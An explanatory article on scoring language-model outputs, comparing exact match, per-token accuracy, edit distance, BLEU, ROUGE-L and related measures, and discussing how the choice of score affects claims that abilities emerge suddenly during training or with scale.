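# Exact-Match and Partial-Credit Scoring of Generated Sentences, and When a Model Appears to Learn

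## Sentence-construction tasks and claims of sudden learning

Exact match and partial credit are two ways to score a sentence written by a language model. Exact match gives the sentence a 1 if it is identical to the target and a 0 otherwise. Partial credit is any score that rises as more of the sentence is right. Researchers use both to identify when a model learns a task. They test a model repeatedly during training, or test a series of increasingly large models, and look for the point at which the score starts to rise. From 2022 on, some researchers reported that certain abilities appear suddenly, after a long period in which the score hardly changes. Others replied that the suddenness may come from the scoring rule. Sentences make a good test case because a nearly correct sentence gets a 0 under exact match but can score high under partial credit.

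### Tokens, training and loss

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common English words are mostly single tokens, while longer or rarer words often break into several. In *Language Re-generation*, Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) shuffled the tokens of a passage containing "ascertained", and the pieces "ascert" and "ained" ended up in different places.

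In next-token prediction, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. Basic training consists almost entirely of this task. The training program feeds the model real text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it, from millions to hundreds of billions of them) so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Generating text also requires a rule for choosing a token based on these probabilities. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, give greedy decoding as the simplest such rule, which repeatedly appends the most probable token to the text. The usual alternative is sampling, which draws the next token at random according to the probabilities.

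Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model's predictions fit the text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, so lower is better. Loss can improve while the written output stays the same. For example, a model completing "the cat sat on the" might give "floor" a probability of 0.30 and the correct token, "mat", a probability of 0.05. If training raises "mat" to 0.25, the loss on that token falls from about 3.0 to 1.4, but greedy decoding still produces "floor". The output changes to "mat" once its probability passes that of "floor".

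Each training step changes a model's parameters slightly. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at a particular step, so that researchers can test the model as it was then. In Pythia, a suite of open models made for studying training, each run has 154 checkpoints: one before training begins, one at every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters. Runs with the same architecture, size and data can have different seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs to the suite, bringing five model sizes to ten seeds each, and found training largely stable across seeds, "with some exceptions".

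### Three tasks from one sentence

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, trained a small model on three ways of constructing a sentence. With "the cat sat on the mat" as the example, the tasks look like this:

| Task | What the model receives | What it should write |
|---|---|---|
| Free generation | nothing | any valid sentence, such as "the cat sat on the mat" |
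| Unscrambling | "mat the on sat cat the" | "the cat sat on the mat" |
| Conditional generation | "cat", "mat" | any valid sentence containing both words, such as "the cat sat on the mat" |

A valid sentence here obeys the grammar and combines only words that belong together. For example, a man can walk to a library, but a telephone can't. The actual training text is in an artificial language with words like "subj5" and "descriptor1496", each of which is a single token. Free generation makes up 80 per cent of the training examples, and the other two tasks make up 10 per cent each.

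The tasks differ in how many answers are correct, which limits how they can be scored. Free generation has no target sentence, so a checker can only test whether the output is valid. Conditional generation has many good answers. *CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) presents an English version in which the words "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw" might become "a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it". The dataset holds 79,000 sentences for 35,000 sets of words, more than two per set on average.

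In an unscrambling task, exact match accepts only the original sentence, but the same English words can sometimes form another acceptable one. The six words of the example have 360 distinct orders, including "on the mat sat the cat", which is a good sentence, and "the mat sat on the cat", which is at least grammatical. A zero on exact match can therefore mean either a bad sentence or a good one in a different order. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing models on fixed four-character expressions instead of sentences. It uses 3,543 expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with one accepted order and 23 possible scramblings.

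### Learning curves and their two horizontal axes

A learning curve plots a score against some measure of how much learning has taken place. In one common form, the horizontal axis is the number of training steps in a single run, and the points are successive checkpoints of one model. Lubana and colleagues draw curves of this kind. Their model gets fresh sentences at every step, so the axis also measures the amount of data.

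The other common form compares different models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, plot each finished model as a single point, with its score on the vertical axis and its training compute on the horizontal axis. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The curves look much the same with parameter count on the horizontal axis, because most developers of that period increased compute and parameter count together.

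A jump in score over training steps is not evidence of a jump over model size, or vice versa. Suppose every run acquires an ability suddenly, at a step that depends on its seed, and larger models tend to acquire it sooner. Each run's score then jumps during training, but the average final score across many runs rises gradually with model size, because the share of runs that acquire the ability before training stops grows gradually.

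Something similar happens in real models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each size. They looked for the first checkpoint at which greedy decoding gave the right next token in a number sequence the model had to repeat. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very small and then rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints. The step at which this happened varied widely with the seed, and it came earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten runs at each of the 160 million and 410 million sizes did.

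Conversely, runs may improve smoothly while the curve across models jumps, because the models are few and far apart. The two largest versions of GPT-3 in the data of Wei and colleagues took 2.3 × 10^22 and 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train, a nearly fourteenfold gap with no model between them. An ability that grew steadily over that interval would look like a single jump. Luck can also affect the curve's shape. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that such curves usually rest on one run per size. By changing only the seed, they obtained both a smooth curve and a sudden one for the same counting task.

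### The 2022 definition of an emergent ability

In their 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They took the idea from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson on how growth in quantity can change the way a system behaves. *Emergence* (2025) reports more than 5,500 citations of the 2022 paper, and Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, describe its definition as the one researchers use most.

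Taken literally, the definition does not require an ability to appear suddenly. An ability that improved gradually over a thousandfold increase in compute would also be absent from small models and present in large ones. Wei and colleagues add the suddenness by saying that extending the trend of the smaller models would not have predicted the ability, and that performance stays near chance up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above it. Both claims depend on a score, since "having" an ability means in practice doing clearly better than chance on some test.

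Many of the best-known examples of sudden learning came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. The models received a couple of solved examples in the prompt and no further training. On a set of arithmetic problems (three-digit addition and subtraction, and two-digit multiplication), OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute. GPT-3's score then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 training operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA's at about 10^23 operations and 68 billion parameters. Both model families are long out of date, and current models can solve arithmetic problems this size without difficulty, but curves like these started the debate about sudden learning.

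The fivefold gap between GPT-3 and LaMDA suggests that the ability has no fixed compute threshold, since it should then appear at about the same compute in both models. Wei and colleagues do not claim that thresholds are fixed. They list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance with 62 billion parameters while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. They suggest better training data as one possible reason.

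Wei and colleagues' 2022 paper also gives the example of recovering a word from its scrambled letters, where performance rose from near zero to clearly above it at around the same model sizes. Lubana and colleagues cite the paper for the statement that unscrambling shows sudden learning in large language models. This example is only loosely related to unscrambling sentences, because putting letters back into a word is a different problem from putting words back into a sentence, especially for a model that handles text in tokens rather than letters. BIG-Bench included a closer task called "undo permutation", in which the model must find the word swaps that restore a shuffled sentence, according to the prompt in *Task Facet Learning* (2024). Wei and colleagues classified that task as "smoothly increasing".

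Two of the co-authors went through 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand and judged 67 of them to be emergent, 42 of those only with PaLM. They concede that the label depends on what one counts as "near-random".

### Why the date of an ability matters

Developers and regulators want to know what a model will be able to do before anyone builds it, and the easiest evidence to get is how smaller models or earlier checkpoints behave. This evidence is useful if abilities grow steadily. If they appear without warning, a score of zero on today's model is almost no help in predicting what the next one can do, because the ability could appear in the next model or never.

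Results on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, were once misread in this way. GPT-3 did no better than chance in the one-shot setting, even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed. Nobody could have determined from GPT-3's flat scores alone whether the model was the wrong kind or just too small.

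The stakes are higher for safety. Lubana and colleagues note that risk-based regulation of AI assumes that someone can anticipate a system's capabilities. Berti and colleagues include manipulation and the spread of misinformation among the abilities worth predicting. Wei and colleagues raise the same worry about risks that might exist only in future models, such as inadvertent deception.

There is reason to doubt that these jumps reflect sudden learning, because exact-match scoring can hide gradual improvement. Mohammadi and colleagues trained a model to restore English text whose tokens they had shuffled within groups of three, and they published its attempts at one passage, about a man called Reggie who is looking for a man called Fleming. At step 200, the model wrote something unrelated about a Steve and a hotel. By step 600, it had restored nearly the whole passage, but wrote "for the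 them place" instead of "for them the place" and "get on" instead of "get hold of". At step 1,000, it had corrected the first error, but the last words were still garbled. Exact match gives all three attempts a zero. A reader who had only that score would conclude that the model learned nothing between steps 200 and 1,000, and would date the ability to the first later checkpoint that got every token right.

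Wei and colleagues warned in 2022 that exact match on long answers may make gradual improvement look like emergence, though they did not think this was a complete explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives their definition of emergence, followed by the 2023 objection from Schaeffer and colleagues that the choice of score produces the suddenness. A score can also hide sudden learning. Overall training loss averages over so many tokens that a model may pick up a narrow skill abruptly with little visible change in the curve. Determining whether a model learned gradually or suddenly therefore starts with what each score counts.

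## How each score is computed, and what it rewards

Suppose the target is "the old cat sat quietly on my mat", and each of its eight words is a single token. The table shows the scores for four possible outputs. The required-words column is for a task that asked for a sentence containing "cat", "sat" and "mat". Higher is better in every column except edit distance, where 0 is perfect.

| Output | Exact match | Per-token accuracy | Token edit distance | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Required words present | Grammatical |
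|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the old cat sat quietly on my mat" (correct) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| "the cat old sat quietly on my mat" (two words swapped) | 0 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1 | no |
| "then the old cat sat quietly on my mat" (one extra word) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1 | yes |
| "on my mat the old cat sat quietly" (different valid sentence) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 1 | yes |

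Among the three wrong outputs, the ungrammatical one comes first on per-token accuracy, second on edit distance and ROUGE-L, and last on BLEU.

### Comparing an output with a target

Lubana and colleagues compute exact match and per-token accuracy from the same comparison. Each position in the target gets a 1 if the output has the same token there and a 0 if it does not. Exact match is the product of these values, and per-token accuracy is their average. For "the cat old sat quietly on my mat" the values are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, so the product is 0 and the average is 0.75. The target should also include an end-of-sentence marker, because otherwise an output that reproduced the target and then continued would count as an exact match.

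Per-token accuracy is very sensitive to alignment. The extra "then" at the start pushes every later word one place to the right, so position 1 holds "then" instead of "the", and position 2 holds "the" instead of "old". None of the eight positions matches, although the output contains the whole target in the right order. An extra "today" at the end would have left all eight words in place.

Token edit distance is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the output into the target, so an extra word adds 1 wherever it appears. Swapping two neighbouring words adds 2, because no single operation exchanges them. "On my mat the old cat sat quietly" has a distance of 6, from three deletions at the front and three insertions at the end. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used this distance as its partial-credit score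 for arithmetic.

BLEU and ROUGE-L come from research on translation and summarisation. BLEU uses n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, it measures the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the target. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty if the output is shorter than the target. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that both sentences contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the subsequence's length divided by the output's length and the subsequence's length divided by the target's length.

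BLEU and ROUGE-L rank the last two types of error in the table differently because BLEU penalises broken runs of words, while ROUGE-L penalises words that are out of sequence. Moving "on my mat" to the front breaks only one of the seven two-word runs, while swapping "old" and "cat" breaks three, so BLEU scores the moved phrase higher. But the move puts three words out of sequence and the swap only one, so ROUGE-L scores the swap higher.

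All of these scores evaluate the finished output. Conditional token accuracy instead measures the chance that the next token is right, given that all earlier tokens were right. Researchers can measure it by feeding the model the correct beginning of the target, so that an early error doesn't affect how later tokens are scored. Otherwise, a model that has wrongly written "then" has to continue from "then", and everything after it may be a sensible continuation of that mistake.

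Bad starts are common in real models. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (*On the Tip of the Tongue*, 2026) asked 16 open models factual questions and supplied only the first token of the correct answer. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token made every model worse. The correct token gives away part of the answer, so the result does not prove that the models knew all of these facts, but it shows that a model that starts an answer wrongly can often complete it when given the correct first token.

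Two of the scores in the table need no target sentence. Lubana and colleagues score conditional generation by the share of required words that appear anywhere in the output. They score free generation by grammaticality, which is 1 if the sentence follows the rules of their artificial language and 0 otherwise. A model can get full marks on one score while failing the other.

### What a model can score without the ability

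A score is hard to interpret without its baseline, the value a model would get with no relevant skill. Suppose a model puts n distinct words in a random order. Each word has a 1/n chance of landing in its own position, so the expected per-token accuracy is 1/n. Only one of the n! possible orders is the target, so the expected exact match is 1/n!. With eight words, the baselines are 1/8 for per-token accuracy and 1/40,320 for exact match.

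The same number can therefore be good on one score and worthless on another. On ten-word sentences, 0.10 is exactly chance for per-token accuracy but about 360,000 times chance for exact match.

Random order is an easy baseline to beat, though, because a model can get a lot of partial credit from knowledge that falls well short of the task. Suppose it has learned where "the", "on" and "my" go in the example and places the other five words at random. It gets three words right for certain and one more on average, so its expected per-token accuracy is 0.5, while its expected exact match is 1/120. If it can place everything except "cat" and "mat" and guesses their order, its per-token accuracy averages 0.875, even though it can't tell which one sat on the other. Something similar happened in Lubana and colleagues' experiment, where per-token accuracy on unscrambling began to rise just as the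 model learned the grammar.

A model can also score points on tests of meaning through grammar alone. Lubana and colleagues use a "type check" to test whether the words of a sentence belong together. Their language has ten classes of things, so a model that writes grammatical sentences but fills in the descriptions at random will pick one from the right class about one time in ten. The baseline for that check is therefore 0.1 rather than 0.

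The share of required words is the easiest score to do well on without the ability being tested, since the words are in the prompt. A model that answered "cat sat mat" would score 1. *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) examines this weakness in CommonGen, the English test of conditional generation. The standard CommonGen score is coverage, the average percentage of the given words that appear in the output, in any inflected form and any order. Sakai and colleagues asked for the words in a specified order and checked the order as well as coverage. With "dog, catch, throw, frisbee", the sentence "A dog leaps to catch a thrown frisbee" passes both checks. A sentence in which the dog catches the frisbee when the boy throws it passes only the coverage check.

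Llama-3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 98.91 per cent on ordinary coverage, which ignores order, and 74.44 per cent on ordered coverage. The 8-billion version scored 72.10 and 23.35 per cent. Sakai and colleagues also ran the test without the words "in the specified order" in the prompt. For the large model, including those words raised ordered coverage by 55 points and ordinary coverage by less than 3, so ordinary coverage reflected almost none of the change in the model's behaviour.

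### Partial credit and the structure of the task

Lubana and colleagues make a more general objection to partial credit. It is easy to invent a score that rises smoothly, they argue, but if the score ignores the structure of the task, its rise need not reflect progress. Their example is the sum 10 + 11. The wrong answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so both are at a token edit distance of 1 from 21. But 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. (The formula they print averages the differences between digits, which gives 0.5 for both answers instead of the 1 they state. The tie remains either way.)

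The example is worse for partial credit than they say, because 11 is one of the two numbers in the question. A model could get one of the two digits right just by copying.

Numerical closeness may not be the right score. If the correct sum is 21, a model that can only estimate might answer 20 or 22 without being able to add a single column. Another might add the last digits correctly but get the tens wrong and answer 11. Which model is closer to learning addition depends on what one counts as learning addition, and ranking them requires choosing a definition. Exact match does not resolve this, because it gives both 22 and 11 a zero.

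Sentences have the same problem. Swapping "the" and "my" in the example gives "my old cat sat quietly on the mat". Swapping "cat" and "mat" gives "the old mat sat quietly on my cat". Both are grammatical, with a per-token accuracy of 0.75 and an edit distance of 2, but the first nearly keeps the target's meaning while the second is nonsense. Distinguishing them requires a score that accounts for word meaning, such as one with a type check that rejects "mat" as the subject of "sat".

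### Different scores favour different outputs

The choice of score also affects which output a model should produce. Suppose the correct answer is one of three two-token strings: (1,1) with probability 0.4, (2,3) with probability 0.3, or (3,3) with probability 0.3. Even a model that assigns exactly these probabilities has to give one answer.

| Answer | Expected exact match | Expected per-token accuracy |
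|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (2,3) | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| (3,3) | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| (1,3) | 0 | 0.5 |

For exact match, the best answer is the most likely string, (1,1). For per-token accuracy, the best answer combines the most likely token at each position, which is 1 in the first position, with probability 0.4, and 3 in the second, with probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The resulting string, (1,3), never occurs. Greedy decoding, the usual method, would produce (1,1) here, because 1 is the most likely first token and only 1 can follow it. A model that had learned the distribution perfectly would therefore have the lowest per-token accuracy in the table when decoded greedily.

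The theory behind this comes from multi-label classification, the task of attaching several yes-or-no labels to one item, such as topics to a news article. Two losses used there are Hamming loss, the share of labels that are wrong, and subset 0/1 loss, which is 1 if any label is wrong and 0 otherwise. With tokens in place of labels, Hamming loss is one minus per-token accuracy, and subset 0/1 loss is one minus the exact-match score. Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues proved in *Regret Analysis for Performance Metrics in Multi-Label Classification* (2010) that the best prediction for subset 0/1 loss is the most probable whole combination, while for Hamming loss it is the most probable value of each label. Minimising Hamming loss therefore requires only the separate probability of each label, as Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues point out in *On label dependence and loss minimization in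 multi-label classification* (2012). Minimising subset 0/1 loss requires knowing how the labels go together.

The two best predictions are the same in at least two cases: when the labels are independent of each other given the item, and when the likeliest combination has a probability of at least 0.5, since each of its parts must then have a probability of at least 0.5. The second case matters for learning curves. When a sentence has only one sensible order, a well-trained model that unscrambles it will usually give that order a high probability, so the two predictions coincide. They can differ before the model reaches that point, which is when researchers look for signs of learning.

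Dembczyński and colleagues also worked out how much a predictor can lose by optimizing for the wrong score. Their worst case for eight labels has ten possible combinations, each with a probability of about 0.1. The combination with all eight labels on is slightly more likely than the other nine, which have one label on or none. Predicting "all on" is best for exact match but gets only about 20 per cent of the labels right on average, against 80 per cent for "all off". Conversely, a predictor that optimizes for Hamming loss can lose almost 0.5 in exact match. These proofs cover yes-or-no labels, but the example with (1,3) shows that the same conflict exists for tokens.

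Other partial-credit scores are no safer as substitutes. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) extends the analysis to the F-measure, which balances how many of the chosen labels are right against how many of the right labels are chosen. Optimising subset 0/1 loss can also give a poor F-measure. *Multi-label classification* (2020), however, proves that a low Hamming loss guarantees a limit on subset 0/1 loss. The limit grows with the number of labels, so it is most useful when there are few.

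When an output has the same length as the target, exact match is at most the per-token accuracy and at least 1 minus the number of tokens times the per-token error rate. With eight-token targets and a per-token accuracy of 0.95, exact match must lie between 0.6 and 0.95. Within that range, it is higher when the errors are concentrated in fewer sentences.

### Benchmarks that report both kinds of score

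Many benchmarks report both an all-or-nothing score and a partial-credit score. Each prompt in IFEval, a 2023 test of instruction following by Zhou and colleagues, contains one or more checkable instructions. Suppose a prompt asks for fewer than 100 words, no commas and all lower-case letters, and the response breaks only the comma rule. The response counts as two successes out of three in instruction-level accuracy and as a failure in prompt-level accuracy.

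Research on sentence ordering, where a model has to restore the order of a paragraph's shuffled sentences, uses its own set of scores. *Topological Sort for Sentence Ordering* (2020) reports the perfect match ratio, which is exact match for the whole order, along with the share of sentences in the right position and Kendall's tau. For a paragraph of n sentences, which has P = n(n − 1)/2 pairs of sentences, tau is 1 − 2I/P, where I is the number of pairs in the wrong relative order. Tau is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse and 0 on average for a random order.

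Tau is meant to help with the alignment problem. *Non-Autoregressive Sentence Ordering* (2023) points out that the order 2, 3, 4, 1 has no sentence in its right position, even though three of the four are in sequence. But tau is also 0 for this order, because half of the six pairs are wrong. Tau also penalizes a moved phrase much more than a small local error. The eight words of "on my mat the old cat sat quietly" get −0.07, slightly worse than the average for random order, while the ungrammatical swap of "old" and "cat" gets 0.93.

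The two kinds of score can differ widely on long lists. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to put twentieth-century events in order, after removing every event the model could not date. With five events, tau averaged 0.88 and the model got 45 per cent of the lists entirely right. With ten, tau was still 0.88 but exact match fell to 10 per cent. With twenty, tau was 0.87 and exact match was zero. Tau stays flat because it depends on the proportion of pairs in the wrong order. A tau of about 0.88 means, on average, less than one wrong pair in a list of five, about three in a list of ten and about twelve in a list of twenty.

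Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman also compared GPT-4.1 with 1,000 random orderings at each list length. On rank correlation, GPT-4.1 was at or above the 95th percentile at every length. On exact match, it fell to the 50th percentile for lists of twenty or more events, because the model and the random orderings all scored zero. GPT-5, at medium or high reasoning effort, ordered lists of every length without a mistake, so its two scores no longer differed.

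Both kinds of score are also common for structured output. The model fills in a form with named fields, usually in a format called JSON, for other software to read. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) uses field accuracy, the share of fields that are right, and document accuracy, the share of documents with every field right.

*SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), an Apple benchmark with nearly 1,800 images, shows very large gaps between exact-match scores for fields and for whole forms. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 71.46 per cent of fields but only 11.38 per cent of whole forms. GPT-5 matched 61.17 per cent of fields and 5.22 per cent of whole forms. Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 8 points lower than GPT-5 on fields but about the same on whole forms, at 5.24 per cent.

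Some of the gap comes from how answers are marked. Feng and colleagues found that many of the fields marked wrong had the right meaning in different words, and one such field fails the whole form. Their field score is instead too lenient, because it doesn't penalize a model for adding fields that should not be there.

They also used partial credit as a training signal, rewarding a small model by the square of its field score. Squaring makes the last few correct fields worth more than the first few: going from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.09 to the reward, while going from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19. In a model already trained on worked examples, this reward raised the field score from 56.5 to 56.9 per cent, but the share of whole forms fell from 7.1 to 6.9 per cent. Both figures allow approximate matches, and the changes are too small to rule out chance, but training on partial credit did not increase the number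 of perfect answers.

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested 21 models, including one from their own company, and reported three grades of strictness. The most lenient is token-level F1, which gives credit for shared words within a field. If the right value is "American" and the model writes "American film director", one of its three words is right and nothing is missing, which makes an F1 of 0.5. Value accuracy gives that field a zero, and the perfect response rate gives the whole form a zero. These are some of their results on 5,000 text records:

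| Model | Token-level F1 | Value accuracy | Perfect response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.884 | 0.830 | 0.526 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.887 | 0.825 | 0.486 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.851 | 0.800 | 0.501 |

GPT-5.4 leads on F1 and GLM-4.7 on the other two scores. GPT-5.4 also beats Gemini 3 Flash Preview on value accuracy but scores lower on perfect responses. Value accuracy also has an alignment problem. Singh and colleagues compare lists item by item, so the right values in the wrong order score zero. They chose this deliberately, for cases such as the lines of a receipt, but concede that it is too harsh where order does not matter.

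On the hardest material, 115 meeting transcripts, value accuracy ranged from 0.088 to 0.237. No model's perfect response rate exceeded 0.9 per cent, or one transcript. Exact match cannot rank the models at rates this low, so they can only be compared by partial credit.

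## From token accuracy to whole-sentence accuracy

A generated sentence matches its target only if the first token is right, the second is right after a correct first, and so on up to the end-of-sentence marker. If c₁ is the conditional token accuracy at the first position, c₂ at the second, and so on, then for a target of L tokens:

exact match = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_L

For every model and task, the share of perfect sentences equals the product of the conditional accuracies, where a token's conditional accuracy is how often it is right when all earlier tokens are right. Suppose a model writes 100 three-token sentences. It gets the first token right in 90 of them, the second in 72 of those 90, and the third in 54 of those 72. The conditional accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75, and their product is 0.54, which matches the 54 perfect sentences out of 100.

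The 0.75 comes only from the 72 sentences that were still perfect after two tokens. If researchers feed the model the correct beginning of every sentence and average over all 100, they include 28 sentences in which the model would already have made a mistake. Those sentences are probably harder than the rest, so the average may be below 0.75. Multiplying such averages therefore may not give the exact-match score.

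### The shortcut p^L

If every conditional accuracy has the same value p, the product becomes p^L. With ten tokens and p = 0.9, this gives an exact match of 0.35. Schaeffer and colleagues use this formula to explain why exact match can rise sharply while the model improves smoothly. They assume that every token is equally likely to be right and that errors are independent, so p is also the per-token accuracy. They acknowledge in a footnote that the independence assumption is false.

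*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to find the length at which a model's success rate drops to a given level s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). For a success rate of one half, that length is about 7 tokens at p = 0.9, 69 at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. Once p is high, small gains in p therefore greatly increase the length a model can reach at a given success rate.

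The same assumptions give an expected L(1 − p) wrong tokens, which is roughly the token edit distance. Schaeffer and colleagues state this correctly in their main text, but in appendix A.2, where e is the error rate, they give the expected distance as about L(1 − e) instead of about Le. For ten tokens and an error rate of 0.1, the printed formula gives nine edits instead of one. They also treat the number of mismatched positions as a lower bound on the edit distance, but it is an upper bound when the output and the target have the same length. The earlier example "on my mat the old cat sat quietly" has eight mismatches but is only six edits from the target.

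### The limits without independence

Without the independence assumption, per-token accuracy only confines exact match to the range given earlier for outputs of the right length. Knowing the accuracy at each position tightens the upper limit:

max(0, 1 − sum of the error rates) ≤ exact match ≤ accuracy at the worst position

The upper limit holds because a sentence with an error at the least accurate position can't be an exact match. Exact match is at the lower limit when each error falls in a different sentence.

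Per-token accuracy does not determine exact-match accuracy. If sentences have ten tokens and accuracy is 0.9 at every position, exact-match accuracy can be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. In 100 such sentences, 100 of the 1,000 tokens are wrong. If all the errors fall in the same ten sentences, the other 90 are perfect. If every sentence has exactly one error, none are perfect. If the errors are independent, about 35 are perfect.

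Estimating exact match as p^L, where p is the average token accuracy, assumes that errors are independent and that every position is equally hard. If errors are independent but some positions are harder than others, exact match is lower than p^L, because unequal numbers have a smaller product than equal numbers with the same mean. If errors cluster in the same sentences, exact match tends to be higher than p^L.

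### One hard token

Suppose a model always gets nine tokens of a ten-token sentence right and always gets the tenth wrong until it learns that one too. If q is its accuracy on the tenth token, exact match equals q and per-token accuracy equals 0.9 + 0.1q. As q rises from 0 to 1, exact match also rises from 0 to 1, but per-token accuracy rises only from 0.9 to 1, so partial credit makes a real change look small. Both scores rise as suddenly or gradually as the model learns the token.

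Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, report a real case that comes close to this. They trained a two-layer model to multiply four-digit numbers and write the eight digits of the product, starting from the ones. Training levelled off with about 81 per cent of digits right but only about 1 per cent of whole answers right. The shortcut gives 0.81^8, or about 19 per cent, for whole answers.

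The model quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest. It never properly learned the four in between, which depend on many pairs of input digits and on the carries from lower columns. If the other four digits were always right, the middle four must have been right about 62 per cent of the time on average. If each middle digit had been right at that rate, independently of the others, 15 per cent of answers would have been perfect. Only 1 per cent were, which suggests that some of the middle digits were much worse than others, that the errors tended to fall in different answers, or both.

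A 12-layer model did no better, so size was not the obstacle. But when Bai and colleagues also trained the two-layer model to predict the running total behind each digit, it reached 99 per cent accuracy. Per-digit accuracy could rise by at most 19 points, while whole-answer accuracy rose by about 98. The model could not get many whole answers right until it learned the sixth-lowest digit, which it learned last.

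Middle digits can also be difficult in numbers longer than four digits. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) reports that the accuracy of a model trained on 12-digit multiplication dropped in the middle of the product, even where the first and last digits were exact.

The hard token can also come first. In a task from *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), several paths lead out from one start node, and the model must write the path that reaches a given goal. Only the first step requires a choice, and the model then follows the path it chose. With five paths of ten nodes each, a model that picks a path at random and follows it correctly has a conditional accuracy of 0.2 on the first node and 1 on the other nine, or 0.92 on average. When it writes the path by itself, a wrong first node makes every later node wrong, so its per-token accuracy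 and exact match are both 0.2.

In that experiment, seeing the correct earlier nodes during training let the models predict most of the path without working out where it led. Once the researchers hid those nodes, the models could learn to predict the first node.

### Where errors fall in real outputs

In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) measured accuracy letter by letter. They asked four models with about 7 billion parameters each to spell out single tokens of at least five letters, such as "libert". Every model got the first letter right more than 94 per cent of the time. Accuracy then fell steadily but was still above 70 per cent at the fifth letter. The share of tokens spelled entirely correctly ranged from 58.86 per cent for Amber to 94.41 per cent for LLaMA3-8B.

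Whole-token accuracy was nearly the same for tokens of 5 letters and tokens of 14. If letter errors were independent and per-letter accuracy were 0.93, it would have fallen from 0.70 to 0.36. This suggests that spelling errors cluster, so that a model tends to spell a token entirely right or get several letters wrong, whatever the token's length. The long tokens may also have appeared more often in training, since long strings usually get a token of their own only if they are common.

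Models make both clustered and scattered errors in long addition. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits without a calculator. Two kinds of mistake accounted for most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted sideways, which can make digits wrong throughout the answer. In a close carry error, it carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10, which usually changes only a few digits. For most models, the distribution of edit distances between wrong and correct answers therefore had two peaks, one at small distances and one at large distances.

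Carry errors were nearly independent. If a sum has n columns where such an error is possible and the model fails at each with probability p, it gets them all right with probability (1 − p)^n. Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 such columns by counting how many the model got right before its first failure. The counts were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, though several models were less likely to fail at the last of the 15. The shortcut can work, but the exponent has to be the number of places where the model might fail, which here was only about a fifth of the columns.

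In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about ordinary text. They distinguish a few "key" tokens, which depend on distant context, from most tokens, which become nearly certain as context builds up. They cite an estimate that about 9 per cent of tokens are key, and conclude that long texts fail much less often than (1 − e)^n implies, where n is the number of tokens and e is the error rate per token.

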